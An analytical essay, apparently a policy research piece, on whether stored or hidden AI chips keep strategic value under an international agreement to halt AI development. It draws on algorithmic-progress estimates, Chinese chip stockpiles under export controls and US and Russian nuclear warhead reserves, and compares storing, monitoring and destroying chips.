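There are enough advanced AI chips in the world that even a tiny hidden fraction could matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million worldwide, of which Epoch could match 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China. Some of the others belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. If someone hid 0.1 percent of the world's chips, they would have about 20,000, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours if all were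 H100s.

### Better methods make old chips more capable

If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, chips stored for t years can do what r^t times as many could have done at the start, provided their owner has the new methods.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, the company's leading model of 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It derives a rate of progress of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison.

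Broader estimates vary enormously. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from research on language models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about sixfold. It treats a model's capability as the sum of one part that depends on training computation and another that depends on the quality of the methods. Capability rises by 0.168 units each time computation increases by a factor of e (about 2.72), while better methods add 0.297 units a year. One year of better methods is therefore worth

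e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much computation. The factor 0.168 comes from families of models whose developers used one recipe at several sizes, and the result is sensitive to which family one picks. Across three families, the yearly improvement ranged from none at all to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing AI capability falls. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the computation used to reach that level. The median line shows a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average shows about 60-fold. The author expects a drop of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. In a comment on the full version, one reader found a 16- to 26-fold drop plausible for the cost of reaching given benchmark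 scores, but thought it overstated progress in algorithms.

A best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post of February 2026 that gives its author's view rather than Epoch AI's. The estimates also have a bearing on the thresholds in the MIRI draft, under which a training run below 10²² operations needs no report or approval:

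| Yearly rate | Basis | Gain in five years | Years until 10²² operations do what 10²⁴ do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | Small experiments on model design, extrapolated | 55× | 5.7 |
| 3× | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 243× | 4.2 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7,800× | 2.6 |
| 10× | Author's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 100,000× | 2.0 |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation for catching up | 3.2 million× | 1.5 |

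The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Even if algorithms become only three times more efficient each year, after a little over four years such a cluster could do in a week what the draft now bans outright.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in running models improves about threefold a year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026, compares this figure with two others and notes that all three imply that the required computation halves every six to eight months. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one of the three figures is about training and another is about running finished models.

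The higher measured rates of progress may not apply to stored chips. Much of that progress probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers often use a larger model to make such data, or train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. Someone who takes chips out of storage can use these methods to catch up with an existing model, but not to surpass the best one available.

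Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the past progress came from using such designs in larger training runs, the owner of a fixed stock of chips cannot expect the same gains year after year. The experiments were small, and applying their results to modern training runs means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

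A threefold increase a year is therefore a sensible working figure for a stored stock. It is near the low end of the estimates. Even so, at that rate 100,000 H100s would be as capable after five years as 24 million would have been at the start.

Algorithmic progress also makes small hidden stocks more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a job that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in about two years. They conclude that as the required computation falls, searching for hidden facilities will stop working before monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips does.

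### How an agreement sets the pace of obsolescence

Both rates depend on companies making as many chips as they can sell and researchers publishing or copying one another's methods. An agreement could stop either process. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 stored H100s over five years if production otherwise grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress ran at threefold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring devices that could resist a government's tampering would take two to five years to develop, so owners might have to keep some chips in storage for about that long.

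| | Algorithmic progress continues | Algorithmic progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip production continues** | Share falls to 1% of what it was; the stock can do what 24 million H100s could do at the start | Share falls to 1% of what it was; the stock can do what it always could |
| **Chip production stops** | Share holds steady or rises; the stock can do what 24 million H100s could do at the start | Share holds steady or rises; the stock can do what it always could |

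If both trends continue, the reserve is poor insurance for anyone who can buy new chips. It could be used to train a system far more capable than today's, but many other people could train one too, and the owner could immediately rent or buy much more computing power if the agreement failed. The reserve would still be valuable to a government that nobody will sell to.

Stored chips are least useful strategically if chip production continues but algorithmic progress stops, because rivals keep adding hardware and no new methods make the stored chips more capable. After five years, their owner could repeat the training runs from the year the chips were stored, but rivals with a hundred times the hardware could do much larger ones.

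Old chips become extremely valuable if factories stop but research continues, because no new chips are being made and each existing chip becomes more capable every year. Stored chips might also make up a larger share of working chips over time, because those in use wear out. If owners lost 9 percent of their running chips a year, the highest rate consistent with Meta's experience, only 62 percent would be left after five years, and the share held in a small stored stock would rise by about 60 percent.

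If both stop, a chip reserve is much like a warhead reserve. The owner has to maintain it, but nothing better becomes available to replace it.

The MIRI draft is close to this last combination. It bans research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to manufacture them. Factories could continue to make existing designs under supervision, but the coalition's leading members could limit yearly output to a level that lets owners replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. If the limit let the world's stock grow by 10 percent a year, a stockpile would keep 62 percent of its original share after five years instead of 1 percent. The H100 would also have no successors beyond those already designed. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative, which would keep the share from falling at all.

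A research ban might work less well than this. Scher and colleagues note that the invention of the transformer cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery in a secret laboratory would raise the value of every chip the laboratory's owner could obtain.

Most other proposals would let obsolescence run faster. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only two, the MIRI draft and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap chip production. The other six concentrate on tracking chips or checking what they do. Unless such a plan also restrains research, production and research both continue, and a stored chip loses share about as fast as it does now. The same is true of Greenblatt's suggested deal to destroy a fraction of existing chips. If each side destroyed half its chips but factories kept producing as before,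 new production would replace the loss in about five months.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, would have chipmakers keep producing AI chips but add to each new one a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to other countries how the chip has been used and enforce rules on its future use. An international body would register AI chips without this processor and make sure that nobody stockpiled them in secret data centers. An H100 would then be slow and inefficient compared with new chips, but someone who wanted to break the rules might still prefer it because it has no built-in controls.

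Premise 2, that stored chips lose their usefulness within a few years, therefore depends partly on the terms of the agreement. It is most accurate when usefulness is measured by the chips' share of total computing power and the agreement doesn't limit chip production. A strict agreement would preserve much of the value of the chips it covers.

### Stockpiles under export controls

Export controls provide a partial test, because they cut a country off from new chips while the rest of the world keeps making them. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips, until the government banned those too in October 2023, according to Epoch AI.

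Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s sold between late 2022 and the end of 2023. At the end of 2023, these chips together had the computing power of about 155,000 H100s, nearly 10 percent of the total for all Nvidia and Google chips sold since the start of 2022. By the end of September 2024, their share had fallen to less than 4 percent.

Chinese companies kept using H800s after the ban. Tencent told investors in November 2023 that it had enough of them for at least a couple more generations of its main AI model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2 percent of the number sold, and released the model in December 2024, 14 months after the ban. The training run took under two months and exceeded the limit that Scher and colleagues later proposed. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and DeepSeek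 used A100s for early experiments with a smaller model while developing R1, its reasoning model of January 2025.

Nvidia's H20 chip for China shows why counting operations can be misleading. Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. Each has only 0.15 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the total was about 144,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and can read it faster, which suits it to running models. A reserve of H20s would therefore be worth much more for running existing models than for training new ones.

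Huawei's stockpile is closer to a stored reserve, because it consisted of parts set aside for later use. The company designs its own Ascend AI chips but has trouble getting them made. The chips need dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the dies. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply in late 2024. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of memory, mostly from Samsung, before American controls on memory sales to China took effect at the end of 2024.

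Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so the stored dies were enough for about 1.45 million chips and the stored memory for about 1.6 million. By Epoch AI's conversion, 1.45 million 910Cs would equal about 1.1 million H100s, though some of the dies went into an earlier model and others would have failed in assembly.

Huawei used the parts. In 2025 the research company TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, an older type than the H100 uses. It was already outdated on the open market, but SemiAnalysis came to see memory as the main limit on Huawei's production, since Chinese factories could not yet make enough of their own.

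The delay hurt Huawei, because the world's computing power tripled in 2025 and a die that stayed in the warehouse all year lost two-thirds of its relative value. But Huawei could still use the die in the same chip, and it had no better way to get that chip. This fits premise 3, that a reserve should be measured against what its owner could do without it.

Even so, China has received only about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Yet a tenth of the new computing power was enough for China to stay within months of the leaders on cybersecurity tasks. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for those tasks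 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it performed as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

The evidence is a limited test of storage because Chinese companies kept most of their Nvidia chips running. They could also rent computing power abroad, buy smuggled chips and learn from American models, so the stockpiles were only part of the reason they kept up. Still, the case shows that companies will use chips and parts that have lost most of their relative value when they cannot easily replace them.

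### Whether only the frontier needs governing

One argument for not worrying about old chips is that whoever has the most computing power will always reach a dangerous capability first. Governments that control the few companies at the frontier would then see each danger coming and have time to prepare before the owners of older chips catch up.

The concentration of computing power supports this view. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the owner of a fixed stock falls behind the leaders by another factor of five each year. Better algorithms don't close this gap because they help everyone, and if they work best at large scale, the leaders gain more. Five companies are also much easier to inspect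 than every warehouse that might contain a few hundred H100s.

But the lead in capability is short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were behind by a year or less. The owner of old chips can download such a model instead of training one. The leaders' larger share therefore gives everyone else some months of warning. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can build defenses. Scher and colleagues think it would often be too little, because some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favor the attacker, and even good defenses take time to put in place.

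The view that old chips lose their strategic value fits a race better than a halt. As long as the leading companies keep advancing, a stock of 100,000 H100s falls further behind them every year. If an agreement halts their training, the frontier stops advancing, and the same stock could repeat the largest known training run in two months.

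## Production capacity as the alternative to a stored reserve

A government that gives up a reserve can build a new one if it still has the factories. Under premise 3 of the argument from obsolescence, a reserve is valuable only for what its owner could not do without it, so much of its value is the time it saves over building a new one. The United States would need 24 years to make enough plutonium pits for its 1,930 reserve warheads at 80 pits a year, a rate it has not reached since the Cold War. The chip industry could replace half the world's AI chips in about six months.

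### Responsive infrastructure

In the 1990s the Clinton administration called its nuclear policy "lead and hedge". It would lead by cutting deployed forces, and hedge by keeping enough warheads in storage and enough room on its missiles to reverse the cuts. The Bush administration introduced another kind of hedge in its 2001 nuclear posture review, the policy statement on nuclear forces that a new administration usually issues. A "responsive infrastructure" of laboratories and factories would repair or make warheads quickly enough that the country would need fewer spares.

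The Obama administration's 2010 review, quoted in The Washington Times (2010), said that with modern facilities and more investment in staff the country could "substantially reduce the number of nuclear weapons we retain as a hedge". According to Kristensen, NNSA planned that year to raise its capacity from 20 warheads a year to 80 by 2022. The first Trump administration's 2018 review set a goal of at least 80 pits a year by 2030, The Cipher Brief reports. The Biden administration also endorsed full-scale production in 2022. Kristensen told The Washington Times (2022) that the plan was to increase production capacity in order to shrink the technical hedge, the part of the reserve that guards against the failure of a warhead type.

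People who want more weapons production also treat production capacity as an alternative to stored warheads. In *Aged U.S. Nuclear Stockpile and Infrastructure Must Evolve to Address 21st-Century Threats*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dodge (2018) attributes the relatively large number of US warheads partly to the country's inability to design new ones.

How many stored warheads a factory can replace depends on how much warning the country gets. Suppose it might need N extra warheads within t years, and its factories take s years to start and then make c warheads a year. The smallest reserve that covers the need is

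R = N − c × (t − s)

If the country might need 1,000 extra warheads in ten years and its factories already make 80 a year, it has to store only 200. If it might need them in three years, it has to store 760, or 920 if the factories take two years to start.

Factories are therefore a good substitute for stored warheads when a problem develops slowly, as when surveillance shows that a part is aging, but not in a sudden crisis. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which wants the United States to deploy more warheads, calls loading stored ones onto missiles the most rapid way to strengthen US forces. The sudden failure of a whole warhead type falls between these two cases. For example, making new pits for all of the roughly 400 W88s would take five years at 80 a year or 13 years at 30 a year.

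### Pit production against its targets

The United States lost the ability to make pits in quantity when the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado closed in 1989. Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang, and NNSA (2023) still put the laboratory's total since 2000 at about 30. Congress required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. An NNSA spokesman would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, because the answer is classified.

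Actual output is therefore secret, but the dates for reaching the main targets have slipped:

| Target | Original date | Current expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pits a year at Los Alamos | 2026 | December 2028 |
| 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and Savannah River together | 2030 | Early to mid-2030s, or later |

Los Alamos managers said in early 2026 that they were ahead of schedule for the 2028 date, ExchangeMonitor reports. David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programs, set a higher goal in a February 2026 memo: at least 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, reads the memo as also asking for the ability to make 100 a year. But the wording reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog, is "enable production of 100 pits", without specifying a yearly rate. According to Salem (2026), in *Williams*, NNSA's administrator, Brandon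 Williams, spoke in August of 100 pits by December 2028, which sounds more like a total than a yearly rate.

The Savannah River plant is at a much earlier stage. GAO reported in February 2026 that its main building might cost more than $22 billion, at least twice the preliminary estimate of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, and that the completion date of September 2035 could slip. In October NNSA set the official cost at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Under the preferred plan, the plant would make 50 pits a year, but the Department of Energy's *Alternatives Analyzed* (2026) includes options for up to 125.

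Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that pits are aging too slowly to justify making 80 a year, much less 205, and warn that rushing to produce them will encourage an arms race. Slow aging is an argument against replacing pits because they are old, but it is a weaker argument against a responsive infrastructure, which would let the country retire reserve warheads even if every pit in them were sound.

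Production capacity can replace a stored reserve only if the reserve shrinks as capacity grows. The 2010 plan paired new factories with a smaller stockpile. Most of the planned cut has since taken place, but without the factories that were supposed to make it safe. The date for making 80 plutonium pits a year has slipped from 2022 to the 2030s.

NNSA could in principle also rebuild a reserve by reusing pits from dismantled warheads instead of making new ones. The limit would then be how fast it could make and assemble everything else. At its 2023 rate of about 200 modernized weapons a year, rebuilding 1,930 warheads would take almost ten years and leave no capacity for the deployed ones. Making that many new pits at 30 a year would take 64 years, but even ten years is slow compared with taking a finished warhead out of storage.

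### Russian remanufacture

Western specialists usually describe Russia as relying on production. In their accounts, Soviet designers expected warheads to last only 10 to 15 years, and Russia has kept its assembly plants busy dismantling and remaking old warheads. Replacing a stockpile of 4,000 warheads every 15 years would require making about 270 a year, more than three times the American target for pits.

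The evidence for this is weak. Russia publishes neither its output nor the service lives of its warheads. Inspectors under New START could count the warheads on a missile but had no right to visit the plants that made them. Outside accounts draw mostly on Soviet practice, remarks by former officials and intelligence assessments whose basis is secret. "Remaking" a warhead could mean recasting its plutonium pit, or only replacing the explosives and electronics around it. Service lives may also have grown, and with a 25-year life, the same stockpile would need only 160 replacement warheads a year. It is reasonable to believe that Russia can make warheads in large numbers, but not to rely on any particular figure.

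Even if the reports of its production capacity are right, Russia has not given up its reserve. Most of the warheads in that reserve are for shorter-range weapons, and Russia normally keeps those warheads in storage. The reserve also includes about 810 strategic warheads. Making that many at 270 a year would take three years if the plants did nothing else.

### How quickly the industry could replace destroyed chips

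If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every T months, it grows by a fraction 0.69/T each month, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. As long as no chips retire, this growth is the industry's monthly output. If the industry keeps producing at its current rate, replacing a destroyed fraction f of the stock takes

f × T / 0.69

months. With a doubling time of ten months, replacing half the stock takes about seven months. Epoch AI's latest estimate of nine months brings this down to six and a half. If output keeps growing as it has, the time is T × log₂(1 + f), which is shorter still:

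| Fraction destroyed | T = 10, constant output | T = 9, constant output | T = 9, growing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 13.0 months | 11.7 months | 8.3 months |

At the current rate, the industry makes about 92 percent of the existing stock of AI chips in a year. Eighty plutonium pits a year would be about 2 percent of the US warhead stockpile.

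The formula assumes that no chips retire, which makes little difference over such a short time. Even if 9 percent of running chips failed each year, replacing half the stock would take only about two weeks longer.

It matters more that the formula assumes undamaged factories and makes all their output available to replace what was lost. A single country has to compete with other buyers. If it owned a share h of the world's stock and can buy a share b of new output, the time becomes

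f × (h / b) × T / 0.69

A country that had 10 percent of the world's stock of chips and can buy 10 percent of the world's output replaces half its chips in six and a half months, the same time the world as a whole needs. If export controls cut its purchases to 2 percent of output, it needs 32 months.

The new chips could at least be installed in the same facilities, because destroying a chip leaves the building, the power connection and most of the cooling in place.

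### Lithography, packaging and memory

Making an AI chip takes several stages, and the slowest one limits how many chips the industry can finish. The first is lithography, in which machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, with optics from the German company Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The treaty commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website notes that most AI chips use versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

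In the next stage, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that no alternative exists at a comparable scale or yield (the share of finished chips that work). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in quantity. If an accident halved packaging capacity, chip output would halve even with every lithography machine running. Replacing half the world's stock would then take 13 months instead of six and a half.

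The United States and China would rebuild at different speeds because they have different access to these companies. Most of the AI chips the United States uses are made abroad, but American companies design them and US allies supply the machines, processors and memory. The main US weakness is its dependence on Taiwan, where a war or blockade could stop most production. TSMC's newer plants in Arizona could not soon make up the difference.

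Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to Chinese companies. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines that need more steps to print the same circuit and leave more chips defective. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese production would be less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, but in peacetime China would probably take much longer than the United States to replace the same fraction of its chips.

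This is a problem for Greenblatt's proposal that both countries destroy an equal fraction. In the earlier example, one country has ten million H100-equivalents, the other has two million, and each destroys half. Suppose the first can buy 92 percent of its original stock each year and the second only 20 percent. After six and a half months, the first is back to ten million and the second has about 1.2 million, so the ratio has risen from 5 to about 8. Without the deal, it would have risen only to about 7. The country with poorer access to factories therefore has more reason to want the deal to limit production too.

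### When the factories close

As long as the factories keep running, destroying chips delays a country with good access to them by months. Closing the factories adds the time needed to reopen or rebuild them, which MIRI's researchers think might be a decade or more if the world gave up the whole industry.

The closure of the Rocky Flats plant is a partial precedent. It left the United States unable to replace its warheads, which made the remaining ones harder to give up. Thirty-seven years later, the country still cannot make 80 plutonium pits a year. That delay overstates how long a determined government would need to restore production, because for much of that time the United States was cutting its stockpile and saw little need for new pits.

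Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt chip production if monitoring failed, because so few plants and suppliers are involved. Factories for leading AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If better algorithms eventually let a violator rely on simpler chips, secret factories would become more feasible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain easier to find than hidden clusters of existing chips.

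The concern with factories also explains why MIRI's draft treaty has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website describes the danger of a country that joins the treaty, builds up its own chip industry with other members' help and then withdraws. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, a state that left with 100,000 imported chips would have about 62,000 working ones after five years, while a state that left with a factory making 100,000 a year would have about 400,000 and could keep adding to them.

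Chips can stay useful for longer than MIRI assumes, so MIRI may be too relaxed about selling them, but this does not weaken its case for controlling factories. Its draft agreement would let monitored production continue because the chips could do useful work and access to them would give countries a reason to join. If governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips.

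David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, went further in April 2026, proposing that governments "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", which means getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He argues that the main companies are few and nearly all in the United States or allied countries, so their governments could shut them down. An international agreement would let countries check on one another. Governments could compensate the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over chips missing from official records.

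Krueger's main reason for dismantling the AI chip supply chain is that the alternatives could be worse. If the chips remain and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, he expects governments to drift toward mass surveillance to stop people from building it, or to bomb data centers in a panic after a disaster. Dismantling the supply chain might require them to watch only former chip engineers and others with the relevant skills. He also thinks dismantling will become less effective the longer governments wait, because chips and the knowledge of how to make them are spreading.

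He expects consumers to lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He probably understates the loss, because advanced factories also make processors for phones, computers and ordinary servers. MIRI's commentary points out that AI chips are easy to tell apart from these other processors, which suggests that governments could stop AI chip production without closing every advanced factory. They would then have to keep inspecting the factories that stayed open.

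*AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its preferred policy, Plan A, is a verified deal between the United States and China that slows AI development but leaves large, declared data centers running. One of the scenario's writers thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that a secret project with, say, 100,000 GPUs could then give its owner a real strategic advantage. Under Plan A, the same project would compete with public ones that had far more computing power. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Plan A and report its claim that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

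According to the same summary, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. By the count Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the remaining 1 percent would be roughly 200,000 chips, enough for two secret projects of 100,000 chips each. If governments destroyed all the other chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 would be the largest in the world. The writer imagined such a project making its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient during prolonged talks on restarting AI development. With a 100-fold gain, its 100,000 chips could do the work of ten million.

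A defender of dismantling replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would not want a secret project. The defender put the chance that spies would discover one at more than 70 percent, and expected other countries to bomb it. The defender also argued that a secret AI would have few robots or other computers to take over in a world that had given up advanced chips. Critics answered that frightened governments would still have an incentive to cheat, because a country might gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allows.

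The defender also suggested that most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would cripple a project that could not buy new ones. The failure data from Meta do not support this. Even at the highest failure rate consistent with those data, about 39 percent of a hidden cluster would still work after ten years. The owner could also keep some of the chips switched off as spares. Closing the factories would stop the hidden stock from growing, but inspectors could not count on it wearing out within a few years.

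## Whether obsolescence makes destruction easier to accept

An agreement to destroy chips must be acceptable to the side that gives them up, and the side that asks for the destruction must gain something from it. Premise 4 of the argument from obsolescence, that parties readily give up what will soon be worthless, concerns only the first side. Destruction might look like a small concession to that side, because companies already expect to replace their chips every few years and factories could replace half the world's stock in about six months.

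### Why an owner might agree

An owner who destroys an H100 gives up only the income the chip would still have earned. If rents fall by 21 percent a year, as in the earlier estimate, that income is about $43,000 if the owner destroys the chip today but $9,000 if the owner waits three years. The United States would give up more by dismantling a reserve warhead, because it could not soon replace it.

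Most chips belong to companies, which bought them to make money and would probably accept money in exchange, whereas no payment compensates as well for the loss of a warhead. If each of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips were worth as much to its owner as an H100, buying out half of them would cost about $440 billion now and $90 billion in three years.

Destruction also ends the doubts that come with storage. Guarding a stored chip is cheap, but inspectors have to satisfy the other side every year that each chip is still there and still switched off, and one broken camera could start a dispute. With destruction, inspectors only have to match each chip's serial number to the register once and watch a machine shred it.

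If the agreement collapsed, an owner with access to the market could buy new chips and might not have to wait long for a data center to house them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months.

### What the other side gains

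These reasons grow stronger as the chips age, but a rival also has less reason to want the chips destroyed. If the chips have fallen so far behind that their owner no longer cares about them, a rival has little reason to fear them or to offer anything for their destruction. A breakout is most dangerous in the first years of an agreement, when the chips are worth most and the owner least wants to lose them.

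A simple example shows how large this effect could be. The amounts are illustrative. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s when an agreement begins, and its rival is considering four arrangements:

- The owner destroys the chips at once.
- The owner puts them in monitored storage and destroys them after three years.
- The owner runs them on permitted work under inspection.
- The owner runs them at a site where the rival could destroy them, as in the Mutually Assured Compute Destruction of the *AI 2040* scenario.

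Rents and storage costs follow the earlier estimates. Inspection costs the owner 10 percent of the chips' income after expenses. A site exposed to a rival costs 20 percent, because customers and lenders would want a discount. The owner then loses these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Destroy now | Store, destroy after year 3 | Monitored use | Site the rival can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
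| 1 | 1,542 | 1,567 | 154 | 308 |
| 2 | 1,109 | 1,134 | 111 | 222 |
| 3 | 768 | 793 | 77 | 154 |
| 4 | 498 | 498 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 285 | 285 | 29 | 57 |
| 6 | 117 | 117 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | about 4,300 | about 4,400 | about 430 | about 860 |

The chips also have value in a breakout. If the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, their share of it falls by 60 percent a year. The next table expresses this share as a percentage of its starting level and multiplies it by the chance that the owner could use the chips for long enough to gain an advantage before the rival stopped it. The assumed chance is 50 percent for chips already running under inspection. It is 25 percent both for stored chips, which would take months to reconnect, and for chips that the rival could destroy but might not.

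| Year | Destroy now | Store, destroy after year 3 | Monitored use | Site the rival can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ease of checking | Easy, and only once | Fairly easy, for three years | Hard, for as long as the chips run | Easy to see the chips, hard to know the threat would work |

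Each figure measures both the reserve's strategic value to its owner and its threat to the rival, since both depend on what the chips could do if the owner broke the agreement. The chances are guesses, and different ones would change the ranking of the last three options but not the fall from year to year.

Storing the chips and destroying them later does little for either side here, because the owner saves no income and the rival has to worry about the chips for three years. By the time the owner destroys them, the rival has already faced 94 percent of the danger that six years of storage would have posed.

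Monitored use lets the owner keep about $3.9 billion of income but doubles the breakout figure compared with storage, so much depends on how good the inspections are. They need not be expensive, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial monitoring hardware for a worldwide agreement would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

Destroying the chips immediately costs the owner the most and benefits the rival the most. Waiting reduces both the cost and the benefit, but the benefit falls faster. At the start, each billion dollars of income the owner gives up removes 23 percent of the chips' original share. If both sides wait until the start of year four, the same sacrifice removes only 7 percent.

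If a limit on chip production held growth in the world's stock to 10 percent a year, the chips would still have 75 percent of their original share at the start of year four, instead of 6 percent. Destroying them after three years of storage would then remove 43 percent of the six-year danger. But the owner's government would have as much reason to keep the chips as the rival has to want them destroyed.

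Premise 4 is most convincing when a chip loses its commercial value before it loses its value to governments. An agreement that banned most uses of AI chips could make them nearly worthless to the companies that own them without reducing what they could do in a breakout. Compensating the companies would then be cheap, and destroying the chips would remove a real danger to the rival. Obsolescence can therefore make companies more willing to give up their chips, but it does much less to persuade a government, which would know as well as its rival what the chips could still do.

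### Objections to Greenblatt's proposal

Greenblatt's proposal that each country destroy a fraction of its chips does not depend on the chips being old. Chips sold in the past two years make up most of the world's computing power, so two countries that each destroyed half of their computing power would have to destroy many new chips. If the deal counted chips instead of computing power, each country could meet much of its quota with older A100s and keep its best chips.

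When someone suggested the START treaties on strategic weapons as a model, a critic called it a bad analogy, arguing that warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence do nothing for its economy, while even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work. An H100 that no longer covers its costs in a commercial data center might still suit a university with cheap power and spare space. The reply was that the difference is worth keeping in mind but the comparison is still useful, especially for people who have never heard of START.

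The critic made an exception for highly enriched uranium, which can become reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to American power companies. It could earn this money only by making the uranium useless for weapons. Chips are a harder case because shredding them destroys their civilian value along with their military value. The loss would be small for very old chips and large for new ones, which are the ones a rival most wants destroyed.

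Counting errors are a more serious problem, and they matter more the deeper the cut. Suppose a country agrees to destroy 90 percent of its chips, but the other side has failed to count 5 percent of the stock. The country keeps the 10 percent that the deal allows and the 5 percent that nobody knows about. It has 15 percent left, half as much again as intended. In general, if the deal destroys a fraction f and the count misses a fraction h, what remains exceeds the plan by

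h / (1 − f)

| Fraction the deal destroys | Excess if the count misses 5% | Excess if the count misses 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 50% | 15% |
| 99% | 500% | 150% |

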